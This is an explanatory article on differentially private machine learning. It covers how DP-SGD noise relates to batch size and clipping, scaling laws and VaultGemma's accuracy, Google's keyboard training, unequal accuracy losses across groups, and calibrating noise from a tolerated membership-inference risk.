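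Tuning with very large batches takes a lot of compute. One shortcut is to tune with a small batch, then multiply the batch size and σ by the same factor, which leaves the noise in the average gradient unchanged. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) gives rules for carrying settings over to wider networks and other batch sizes, but not to deeper networks, where noise builds up from layer to layer.

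### The length of the noise

Once DP-SGD has divided the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size B, each coordinate carries noise with a standard deviation of σC/B. Across d parameters, the noise vector has a length of about

σC√d / B.

With ten million parameters, C = 1 and σ = 1, the length of the noise is about 3,162 (the square root of ten million) divided by the batch size. That is 6.3 at a batch size of 500 and 0.2 at 16,000. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, and is usually much shorter because the gradients of different examples point in different directions. At a batch size of 500, the noise is therefore at least six times as long as the average gradient.

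The gradient still has an effect because very little of the noise lies along any one direction (about 0.002 at a batch size of 500). But each step also moves the model a long way in random directions, which raises the error unless the steps are small. In a simplified analysis that assumes the error curves equally in every direction, noise cuts the best possible progress per step by a factor of 1 + (noise length / gradient length)². For a gradient of length 1, this factor is 41 at a batch size of 500 and 1.04 at 16,000.

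### Why larger batches help

That comparison holds σ at 1, but a larger batch uses each record more often, so σ has to rise to keep ε the same. The table shows the effect for a model with ten million parameters, C = 1 and μ = 1 (ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵). The figures are rough because they use the same long-run approximation for μ as the earlier comparison of runs with 150, 500 and 2,000 steps.

| Records | Batch size | Steps | Gradients computed | σ | Noise length |
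|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 1 million | 0.75 | 4.7 |
| 50,000 | 16,000 | 2,000 | 32 million | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| 50,000 | 16,000 | 62 | 1 million | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| 1.6 million | 16,000 | 2,000 | 32 million | 0.75 | 0.15 |

In the second row, 32 times as much computation shortens the noise by only 40%. Once σ is large, it grows in proportion to the batch size, which cancels the benefit of a larger batch. The third row uses the same amount of computation as the first, but in fewer, larger steps. This helps because the noise needed in each step grows with the square root of the number of steps, as *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* explains. In the last row, the developer has 32 times as many records, so the larger batch has the same sampling rate as the small batch in the first row. σ therefore stays at 0.75, and the noise is 32 times shorter.

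In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) measured the best batch size at ε = 8 for a fixed number of passes through the data. For a photo classifier with 2 million parameters, the best batch size rose from at most 256 without privacy to between 5,000 and 10,000 with privacy. For a language model with 30 million parameters, it rose from between 32 and 64 to between 1,024 and 4,096. In both cases, the best batch size was roughly the one at which the length of the noise vector fell to the clipping norm.

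The study also compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into updates. Without differential privacy, the choice mattered a lot for the language model, and the newer optimiser Muon was best at every batch size. With differential privacy, the differences were much smaller, and the best optimiser depended on the batch size. A developer who reuses settings from ordinary training may therefore choose badly.

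Large batches take a lot of compute, partly because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example, while ordinary training needs only their average. To train VaultGemma, Google used 2,048 chips and combined gradients from 64 rounds of computation for each update. It also shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens so that it could use larger batches. By the formula above, the noise in each update was only about 0.04 clipping norms long, even though the model has a billion parameters.

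### When to take more steps

With a fixed amount of computation, larger batches mean fewer steps, and training needs enough steps to correct earlier updates. In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image models for a fixed number of passes through the data. On one dataset of photos in 100 classes, accuracy dropped when training took fewer than about 20 steps, regardless of the number of passes.

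One recommendation is to compare batch sizes by σ√T, the total noise added over all T steps. The comparison is fair when the number of passes over the data is fixed, because the total then includes the same number of gradients for every batch size. At a small ε, σ√T stays nearly constant over a wide range of batch sizes, so the developer can choose the smallest batch in that range and get more steps with almost no extra total noise.

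The usual advice to use the largest possible batch assumes a fixed number of training steps. In that case a larger batch never makes the noise worse, and its only drawback is more computation. With a fixed number of passes over the data, a larger batch also means fewer steps. Rehn and colleagues found that moderate batches could beat large ones when ε was small.

### How small should the clipping norm be?

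DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to the clipping norm C, so setting C above the length of most gradients adds noise without preserving much more of the signal. Lowering C helps until DP-SGD clips nearly every gradient, after which the signal and the noise shrink together. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022) found that below a certain threshold, a developer who divides C by some factor can keep about the same accuracy by multiplying the learning rate by that factor. Many researchers simply set C to 1 or 0.1.

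A small C also changes how much the model learns from each example. Suppose an easy example has a gradient of length 0.5 and a hard one has a gradient of length 5. The hard example has ten times as much influence on the update when C = 10, but the same influence as the easy one when C = 0.1.

Rehn and colleagues found that this matters most on difficult tasks. On a dataset of photos of 397 kinds of scene, the best C was larger when ε was smaller, and also when the pretrained model was weaker. Earlier theory had suggested the opposite for ε, since more noise makes a large C more costly. They derived the value of C that brings the noisy sum of gradients closest to the true sum in a single step. It is either the length of one of the gradients or

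C* = (N · G) / (N · N + σ²d),

where G is the sum of the gradients longer than C\*, and N is the sum of the same gradients after each is scaled to length 1. If the gradients stayed the same, a larger σ would lower C\*. But a model trained with more noise learns less, so more of its examples remain difficult and keep their long gradients. This raises G and can push C\* up. A developer cannot use the formula directly, because computing it from private gradients would itself leak information, but it explains why a clipping norm chosen without noise can be too small.

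### Fewer parameters, public data and averaging

The length of the noise grows with √d, so training fewer parameters shortens it. Rehn and colleagues started with image models pretrained on public photos and trained only the final layer and some scaling factors, about 0.5% to 1.5% of the parameters. At the same σ, C and batch size, this makes the noise 8 to 14 times shorter than training all the parameters would.

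This works because the model has already learned to recognise general features, such as shapes and textures, from public pretraining. It only has to learn from the private data how those features relate to the new task. A model with random starting weights would learn little if the developer froze 99% of them. Rehn and colleagues describe fine-tuning a public model as the state of the art for training large models privately, although ε then covers only the fine-tuning data.

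Developers can also average the weights from the later steps of training. Each step's noise pushes the weights in a random direction, and averaging cancels some of it. Gaponov and colleagues point out that averaging is post-processing, so it does not increase ε.

### Correlated noise and Google's keyboard

DP-SGD draws independent noise at every step. Google trains its keyboard models with correlated noise instead, so that later rounds partly cancel the noise from earlier ones.

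Suppose training has two rounds and each person contributes to only one of them. Independent noise with a variance of 1 per round gives a total variance of 2. Now let the second round subtract half of the first round's noise. An attacker who sees both updates can combine them to learn more about the first, so the developer has to increase the variance of the underlying noise by 25% to keep the same privacy guarantee. This raises the noise variance of the first update to 1.25 but lowers the variance of the total to 1.56, which is usually worthwhile because the final model depends on the accumulated updates.

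The amount of noise needed also depends on how many rounds each device joins and how far apart those rounds are. In Google's older system, phones computed updates when they were charging and on WiFi. Google could make each phone wait six days between contributions, but it could not plan the schedule exactly. In the system that Google Research announced in October 2026, phones upload encrypted data, and training begins on secure servers once enough uploads arrive.

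For an English model, Google planned 5,000 rounds with 6,500 devices each, or 32.5 million contributions. With 11.8 million uploads, no device had to contribute more than three times, and each device's contributions were at least 1,822 rounds apart. Under the old system, a device could contribute up to eight times, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. Limiting each device to fewer, more widely spaced contributions reduced the noise multiplier needed for the same privacy guarantee from 9.54 to 5.16.

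Google then tested the new models on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best new model had a privacy budget of ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing one. Google Research reports no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people corrected the keyboard's suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

The budget falls by a factor of three in ρ but only about 1.8 in ε, from 6.1 to 3.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ by the simple conversion formula. For Gaussian noise with a known schedule, μ = √(2ρ), so an attacker who starts from even odds could correctly tell whether a device took part at most 63% of the time, down from 71%. Privacy improves without a visible loss for users, although the system has so far trained only small models, with up to 10 million parameters.

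### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform from the resources used to train it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed one for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained versions of BERT, an older language model from Google, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. At each size, they tried 18 noise-batch ratios (σ/B when C = 1) and recorded how the error fell during training.

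Researchers have predicted the error from the model size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio. A privacy accountant can calculate this ratio for any ε, dataset size, batch size and number of steps. The researchers could therefore search for the best way to allocate a given amount of computation without training a new model for every ε.

The best private models were much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without it. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens of text per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues found that for ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000. A smaller model leaves more computation for large batches.

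Computation, data and ε also have to grow together. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, going beyond about 10²⁰ operations did not noticeably reduce the error. The table of batch sizes above shows why, since extra computation did little for a developer with 50,000 records but helped one with 1.6 million a great deal. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

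These predictions come from experiments in which McKenna and colleagues always used batches of 1,024. They simulated larger batches by lowering the noise, which may understate the benefit of large batches. They also assumed that each person contributes one sequence of text. Even so, VaultGemma's final training error was within 1% of the prediction from an updated version of the law. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or roughly 53,000 per parameter.

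### How much accuracy is lost?

Differential privacy greatly reduces accuracy when developers train from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy of about 60% at ε ≈ 1 and just over 80% at ε ≈ 8, compared with more than 99% without privacy. The private results date from 2021 and 2022.

Small language models also lose a lot of accuracy. Gaponov and colleagues' best private model at ε = 8 had an error of 6.33, while an ordinary model trained with the same batch size reached 4.10. This means the private model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about one in 560, compared with one in 60 for the ordinary model. The private model had only about 586,000 training sequences, and the scaling law predicts a large drop in accuracy with so little data.

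VaultGemma had far more data and computing power. The table compares its percentage of correct answers with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma (ε ≤ 2) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
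| SIQA, questions about social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

*VaultGemma* describes the result as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used the data and methods of the older Gemma 2. The gap is largest for general knowledge, plausibly because many facts appear in only a few training sequences and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from each sequence.

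*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the models write freely, using FactScore, the share of a text's factual claims that are correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%. A hospital that fine-tunes VaultGemma so that the privacy guarantee also covers the public training data would therefore start with a model that makes more factual mistakes than Gemma 3 1B.

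### Who loses the most accuracy

The average loss of accuracy can hide much larger losses for some groups. For example, a hospital has fewer records of patients with a rare disease, so the model learns less about them and their gradients stay large. DP-SGD therefore clips their gradients more than other patients'. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) explains that this pulls the average update towards the direction that suits the majority. The noise is the same size for everyone, but it more easily obscures a signal that comes from only a few records.

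*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives these effects for a simple network and traces the unequal losses to clipping, data imbalance, and differences in how strongly each group's distinguishing features stand out from the noise. In experiments, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that private training kept models useful for majority groups while accuracy for underrepresented groups fell to nearly zero.

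How much accuracy a group loses can depend on the complexity of its data as well as its size. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which a majority group lost more because its data were more complex, and in which even a slight imbalance or a large ε led to unequal losses. A very small ε can narrow the gap, but only by making the model worse for everyone.

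Demelius and colleagues found that tuning the private model directly, instead of reusing settings from an ordinary one, did not reliably remove these inequalities, although a 2023 study had suggested that it mostly would. They tested six datasets at ε = 5, trying up to 384 combinations of settings on each. Direct tuning sometimes gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness. The results also depended on the measure used. On a dataset about income, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy, but not in a measure of how well the model ranks people.

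Rehn and colleagues found that when ε was small, a larger clipping norm C improved accuracy on the hardest classes and slightly reduced it on the easier ones. Some developers instead let C follow the typical gradient length during training. As the model learns the common cases, typical gradients shrink and C falls, so DP-SGD clips the gradients of rare cases more. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a lower limit on C, which improved accuracy for the worst-performing class. None of the alternatives tested in the paper had both higher overall accuracy and smaller disparities than this method.

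Much of the large accuracy loss for groups comes from how DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise, so better training methods could reduce it. Even at ε = 1, differential privacy limits the combined influence of 100 patients so loosely that a model still has plenty of room to learn about their disease. But if only one or two patients have a disease, the guarantee itself limits what the model can learn about it.

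## Can the noise be set from a tolerated level of risk?

Developers can decide how often an attacker may succeed and then find the least noise that keeps attackers within that limit. Usually they start with ε instead. They pick a value such as 8, use a privacy accountant to find the noise multiplier σ that achieves it, and only then work out what an attacker could do. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for starting from the attacker's success rate, and it works with DP-SGD. The resulting model still satisfies differential privacy, and the developer can calculate its ε at the end.

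### Attack-aware calibration

Suppose a hospital decides that an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% may detect at most 10% of the patients in its training data. The algorithm then goes like this:

1. Pick a trial value of σ. For this σ, the accountant calculates the distribution of the privacy loss (how strongly an outcome points to Jane's presence) in two cases, with her record in the data and without it.
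2. Find the threshold that the loss exceeds 1% of the time without her record. The most powerful attack with a 1% false positive rate says that Jane was in the data whenever the loss is above this threshold.
3. Calculate how often the loss exceeds the threshold with her record in the data. This is the highest possible true positive rate.
4. If the rate is above 10%, try a larger σ. If it is below 10%, try a smaller one. Repeat until the range of possible values is narrow enough, and keep the smallest σ that meets the target.

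The search works because more noise never helps the attacker. For 10,000 training steps, the search takes about a minute on an ordinary desktop computer. An older method, which builds the trade-off curve from many (ε, δ) pairs, takes one to six minutes for each trial value.

When a developer adds Gaussian noise only once, a formula replaces the search. For a false positive rate α and a false negative rate of at least β,

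σ = 1 / (Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)).

The hospital's target has α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, so σ = 1/(2.326 − 1.282) ≈ 0.96.

The usual way to meet the same target is to set the noise from a single (ε, δ) pair. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the true positive rate is guaranteed to be at most e^ε × 1% + δ, so the hospital needs e^ε ≈ 10, or ε ≈ 2.3. Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 1.76 achieves this.

| | Through one (ε, δ) pair | Directly from the curve |
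|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | 1.76 | 0.96 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 3.9% | 10% |
| Highest accuracy at even odds | 61% | 70% |

Both models meet the target, but the first has almost twice as much noise as it needs. The pair overstates the risk, so the hospital asks for a limit of 10% and gets 3.9%. The second model leaks more than the first because direct calibration adds only enough noise to keep the risk at the hospital's limit. A hospital that prefers the protection of the first model can set its target at 3.9%.

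### How much accuracy this recovers

Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative, using five noise levels with ε between 1.45 and 3.95. They calculated the attacker's highest true positive rate for each model in both ways, then compared models with the same calculated risk. Direct calibration raised accuracy by up to 18.3 percentage points. In simulations of DP-SGD, it cut the noise by up to half. In a table counting people by level of education, it reduced the average error in one case from about three miscounted people to one. They trained each of the main models only once, so the exact gains are uncertain.

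In 2025, Kulynych and colleagues also set the noise from a tolerated risk of reconstruction, using the 1 − f(baseline) bound. They required that seeing the model raise an attacker's chance of success by no more than 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline. Compared with an analysis based on Rényi differential privacy, this bound allowed about 20% less noise, and accuracy on the film reviews rose from 52% to 70%. They attribute the gain to "a more precise privacy calculation alone".

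The gain probably would not be this large on every task. With two possible labels, 52% accuracy is hardly better than guessing, so the extra noise had prevented the model from learning much at all. A developer whose model already works well has less to gain from a 20% cut in noise, and one who already uses the full trade-off curve gains nothing.

### Why the largest advantage is a poor target

A simpler target is the attacker's largest advantage, the widest gap between the true and false positive rates. This target requires the least noise, up to 3.5 times less in Kulynych and colleagues' simulations, but they warn that it can permit strong attacks at low false positive rates.

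Three procedures with the same largest advantage, 50 points, illustrate the problem. The first is randomised response with ε = ln 3. The second adds Gaussian noise with μ = 1.35. The third has a 50% chance of revealing outright whether Jane was in the data, and otherwise reveals nothing.

| Procedure | Highest true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate | At 1% | At 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 30% | 3% | 0% |
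| Gaussian noise | 53% | 16% | 0% |
| Reveals the truth half of the time | 60% | 51% | 50% |

When a person is equally likely to be a member or not, the best attack on each of the three procedures is right 75% of the time, so all three meet the same limit on advantage. But an attacker who needs to be certain that someone is a member could identify nobody from the first two procedures and half of the members from the third. Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend setting the target at a low false positive rate. For procedures that can fail completely, as the third can, they recommend the ordinary method with a very small δ. DP-SGD does not fail in this way.

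The 15-point cap in the 2025 experiment is also a limit on the largest advantage. Alone, the cap would allow an attacker with a 1% baseline to succeed 16% of the time. If the model's trade-off curve is Gaussian, the limit is 2.6%. The cap is therefore much safer for DP-SGD than for an arbitrary procedure.

### Limits on the attacker's odds

Statisticians have approached the same problem by considering what an attacker comes to believe. In *How Much Is Enough?*, Lee and Clifton (2011) argued that ε is not an absolute measure of privacy and proposed a Bayesian way to choose it when the only concern is whether someone is in the data. With δ = 0, the bound on posterior odds lets the hospital set ε to the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which it will let the attacker's odds rise.

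An organisation may tolerate different increases in risk for different attackers. *Prior-itizing Privacy* (Kazan and Reiter, 2024) presents a framework in which the organisation states how much risk it would accept after a release for each level of risk before the release. These choices determine ε.

However, comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after a release also counts what the attacker learns from general patterns, such as the link between smoking and heart disease. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) therefore compares what an attacker would believe after two releases, one that used the person's real record and one that did not. Pathiraja and Reiter base their method on this comparison in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026).

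Take the odds that Jane has a disease if she is in the data, and divide them by the odds if she is not. Before the release, this ratio is the attacker's prior odds ratio, P. Differential privacy with δ = 0 ensures that the release multiplies it by at most e^(2ε). The 2 appears because the attacker compares two possible versions of Jane's record, and the results with each version can differ from the results without her by a factor of e^ε, in opposite directions. If the organisation allows the ratio to grow by a factor of B(P), it needs

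ε = ½ ln B(P).

It calculates this for every P and uses the smallest result.

Pathiraja and Reiter apply the method to a study of Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel disease, with 1,095 participants. They imagine that the researchers recruit 547 people with the disease and 547 without, then pick the last participant at random from either group. An attacker who knows that Jane took part would put her chance of having the disease at 50%. If she did not take part, a well-informed attacker would use the rate in the population, about 0.125%. P is therefore about 800.

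In their illustration, the organisation would let the release multiply this attacker's ratio by five, which gives ε ≈ 0.80. For an attacker with P = 1, who thinks that taking part gives no evidence about having the disease, it would allow only a doubling, which gives ε ≈ 0.35. It would tolerate larger increases for attackers with P below 1, so it uses 0.35, the smallest value. An attacker who knows that Jane took part can then become at most 67% confident that she has the disease.

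Under the rule of choosing the smallest ε, only the lowest value of B affects the noise, so an organisation that sets a detailed schedule of tolerated increases could get the same result from one number. Because of the study's design in the example, knowing that Jane took part raises the estimated odds of her having the disease 800-fold before anyone publishes a statistic, and noise in the statistics cannot reverse this.

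The method assumes that the attacker's beliefs about everyone else do not depend on Jane's presence or diagnosis. This assumption fails when an infection spreads within a household, or when the dataset is small and the attacker knows how many people in it are ill. The method also requires δ = 0, so it does not yet cover the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD. Pathiraja and Reiter suggest extending it to other forms of differential privacy.

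### Identifiability scores

*Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (Bernau, Eibl and colleagues, 2021) also models an attacker's beliefs, but its method covers DP-SGD. The attacker knows two datasets that differ in Jane's record, sees the noisy gradient from every training step, and updates the probability that each dataset was the one used.

This gives two scores of how identifiable Jane is. The first is an upper limit on how certain the attacker can become that Jane's record was used. With δ = 0 and even prior odds, a limit of 90% means ε = ln 9, or about 2.2. The second is the attacker's expected advantage, which reflects how often the attacker guesses correctly across all possible outcomes, not only the worst one.

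Bernau and colleagues also suggest reducing the noise by scaling it to the largest change that one record makes to the gradients on the developer's own dataset, rather than to the clipping norm. They report that, on three standard datasets, attacks then come close to the limits. But an amount of noise that depends on private data can itself reveal something about the data, as can dividing by the exact number of records. The smaller noise therefore lacks the ordinary guarantee, whereas attack-aware calibration reduces the noise and keeps it.

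### Closed-form bounds for chosen attacks

Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, replace the accountant with a short formula. For membership inference at even odds, when neighbouring datasets differ by swapping one record for another, their result amounts to

highest accuracy ≈ Φ(q√T / σ),

where q is the sampling rate and T is the number of steps. If a developer wants to train for 5,000 steps and keep the attacker's accuracy at or below 51%, q can be at most 0.00035σ. With 100,000 records and σ = 2, this means batches of about 70.

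The formula is an approximation that treats Jane's record as contributing a small, steady amount to every step, when the record contributes a lot to a few steps and nothing to the others. Cherubin and colleagues compared the formula with an accountant at a sampling rate of 0.001. The error in the attacker's advantage was at most about one percentage point when σ was at least 1 and training lasted for up to 50 passes through the data. They advise against using the formula when σ is below 1, which rules it out for a model like VaultGemma. Even when σ is at least 1, a developer with a strict target should check the final settings with an accountant, because an accuracy of 51% corresponds to an advantage of only two points, and an error of one point would be half of that.

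The formula also limits only the largest advantage, so it is loose at low false positive rates. In one example, it allowed a true positive rate of 3.8% at a false positive rate of 1%, while the full trade-off curve allowed 1.2%.

Cherubin and colleagues also give a bound for attribute inference. If the hidden attribute is age, their software tries every possible age for each record in the batch during training and measures how far apart the resulting clipped gradients are. If changing the age hardly changes the gradient, the model can reveal little about it. They tested this on a table of US adults and a dataset of shopping records, again assuming even odds:

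| Dataset and hidden attribute | Highest accuracy, membership | Highest accuracy, attribute |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, age | 56% | 53% |
| Shopping records, whether the customer bought one particular item | 57% | 51% |

A developer worried only about the attribute could therefore use less noise. This makes sense for a census, where everyone knows that Jane took part, but not for a cancer clinic, where being in the data is itself sensitive. The calculation takes a lot of computation when the attribute has many possible values, although an approximation reduced this about tenfold. The developer also has to train the model to learn the bound, and should not publish it if membership is secret, because the bound can reveal whether a record was in the data.

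### Measures outside differential privacy

Some researchers measure leakage directly instead of starting from neighbouring datasets. Cyffers argues that any sound method should be expressible in terms of differential privacy, or its proponents should justify why it is not. She also expects them to say whether the protection survives post-processing and repeated releases. Two alternatives, maximal leakage and PAC Privacy, fare differently on these tests.

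Maximal leakage, developed by Ibrahim Issa, Aaron Wagner and Sudeep Kamath, measures how many times more likely an attacker is to guess a secret after seeing the output, for whichever secret the output helps with most. This factor is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the highest probability that any possible dataset gives each output. In the coin-flip survey about drug use, the highest probability is 3/4 for a yes and 3/4 for a no, so the factor is 1.5. This matches the rise in an interviewer's chance of being right from 50% to 75%.

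Maximal leakage assumes only which datasets are possible, not how likely each one is. Post-processing cannot increase it. Over repeated releases, the total factor is at most the product of the factors for the individual releases.

Maximal leakage also implies a differential privacy guarantee. If the factor is F, switching from one dataset to another can change the probability of any set of outcomes by at most F − 1, so ε = 0 and δ = F − 1. For the survey, δ is 0.5. This guarantee has the same weakness as a limit on advantage, because a procedure with a factor of 1.5 might reveal a secret outright half of the time. A factor of 2 allows a procedure to publish Jane's yes-or-no diagnosis every time, but it would raise the chance of guessing a random nine-digit number only from one in a billion to two in a billion. Maximal leakage is therefore more useful for secrets that are hard to guess.

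Probably approximately correct (PAC) Privacy, which Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas proposed in 2023, makes the strong assumption that the data is a random draw, such as a random half of a list of patients, from a source that the developer can sample repeatedly. The developer runs the computation on many such draws, measures how much the results vary, and adds enough noise to hide most of the variation.

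For a computation that produces a single number, let s be the standard deviation of the results across draws and t the standard deviation of the added Gaussian noise. The output then carries at most ½ ln(1 + s²/t²) nats of information about the draw. To keep an attacker who starts from even odds below 60% accuracy, this bound must be at most about 0.02, so t must be about five times s. The developer does not need to clip anything or prove how much one record could affect the result, so the method suits programs that are too complicated to analyse. For a neural network, however, estimating s requires training the model many times.

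Post-processing cannot weaken this guarantee either. For releases planned in advance with independent noise, the information limits add up. Adaptive releases are harder to cover because the data no longer look like a fresh random draw once someone has seen the first result, so the noise measured for a second computation may be too small.

There is no general way to convert a PAC Privacy guarantee into a differential privacy guarantee. If a computation gives the same result for every draw from the list, PAC Privacy requires no noise, even if adding one unusual patient from outside the list would change the result completely. Its limit is also an average over draws, whereas differential privacy must hold for the dataset the hospital actually has. By Cyffers's standard, the hospital would have to justify relying on the random draw. It could do so if it selected the patients at random and kept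 the selection secret, but not if it used every record it had.

### What calibration leaves to judgement

Sarwate and colleagues call the choice of privacy parameters "arguably the most important challenge" for people who want to use differential privacy, and suggest attack-aware calibration as a promising response. Calibration replaces a question about ε with questions that a hospital's managers can understand, but the managers still have to answer them. Kulynych and colleagues do not say which error rates to aim for. Scientists often accept a false positive rate of 5%, but it is unclear whether that rate would satisfy data protection law.

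The hospital also has to choose which attack to guard against, and the choice can make a model look safer without changing it. For Cherubin and colleagues' model of shopping records, an attacker's accuracy is at most 57% when inferring whether someone is in the training data and 51% when inferring the one purchase they examined. Reporting only the second figure would be truthful but could mislead customers who want to hide that they are in the data.

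The choice of baseline can understate the risk even more. Suppose an organisation promises that its model will add no more than five percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and assumes that the attacker starts with a one-in-10,000 chance. For Gaussian noise, the 1 − f(baseline) bound allows μ = 2.08, and the promise holds for that attacker. But with the same noise, an attacker who starts at 10%, perhaps from knowing Jane's age and symptoms, could succeed up to 79% of the time. At the worst baseline, the gain could reach 70 points.

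Kulynych and colleagues warned about this danger in 2025. They say organisations need to justify the baseline and show that it represents realistic threats, and they recommend the worst-case baseline for high-risk releases such as public models. They leave procedures for estimating baselines in particular applications to future work. Until these exist, an organisation could publish the whole trade-off curve with its promise, so that anyone who thinks the baseline is too low can recalculate the risk with a higher one.
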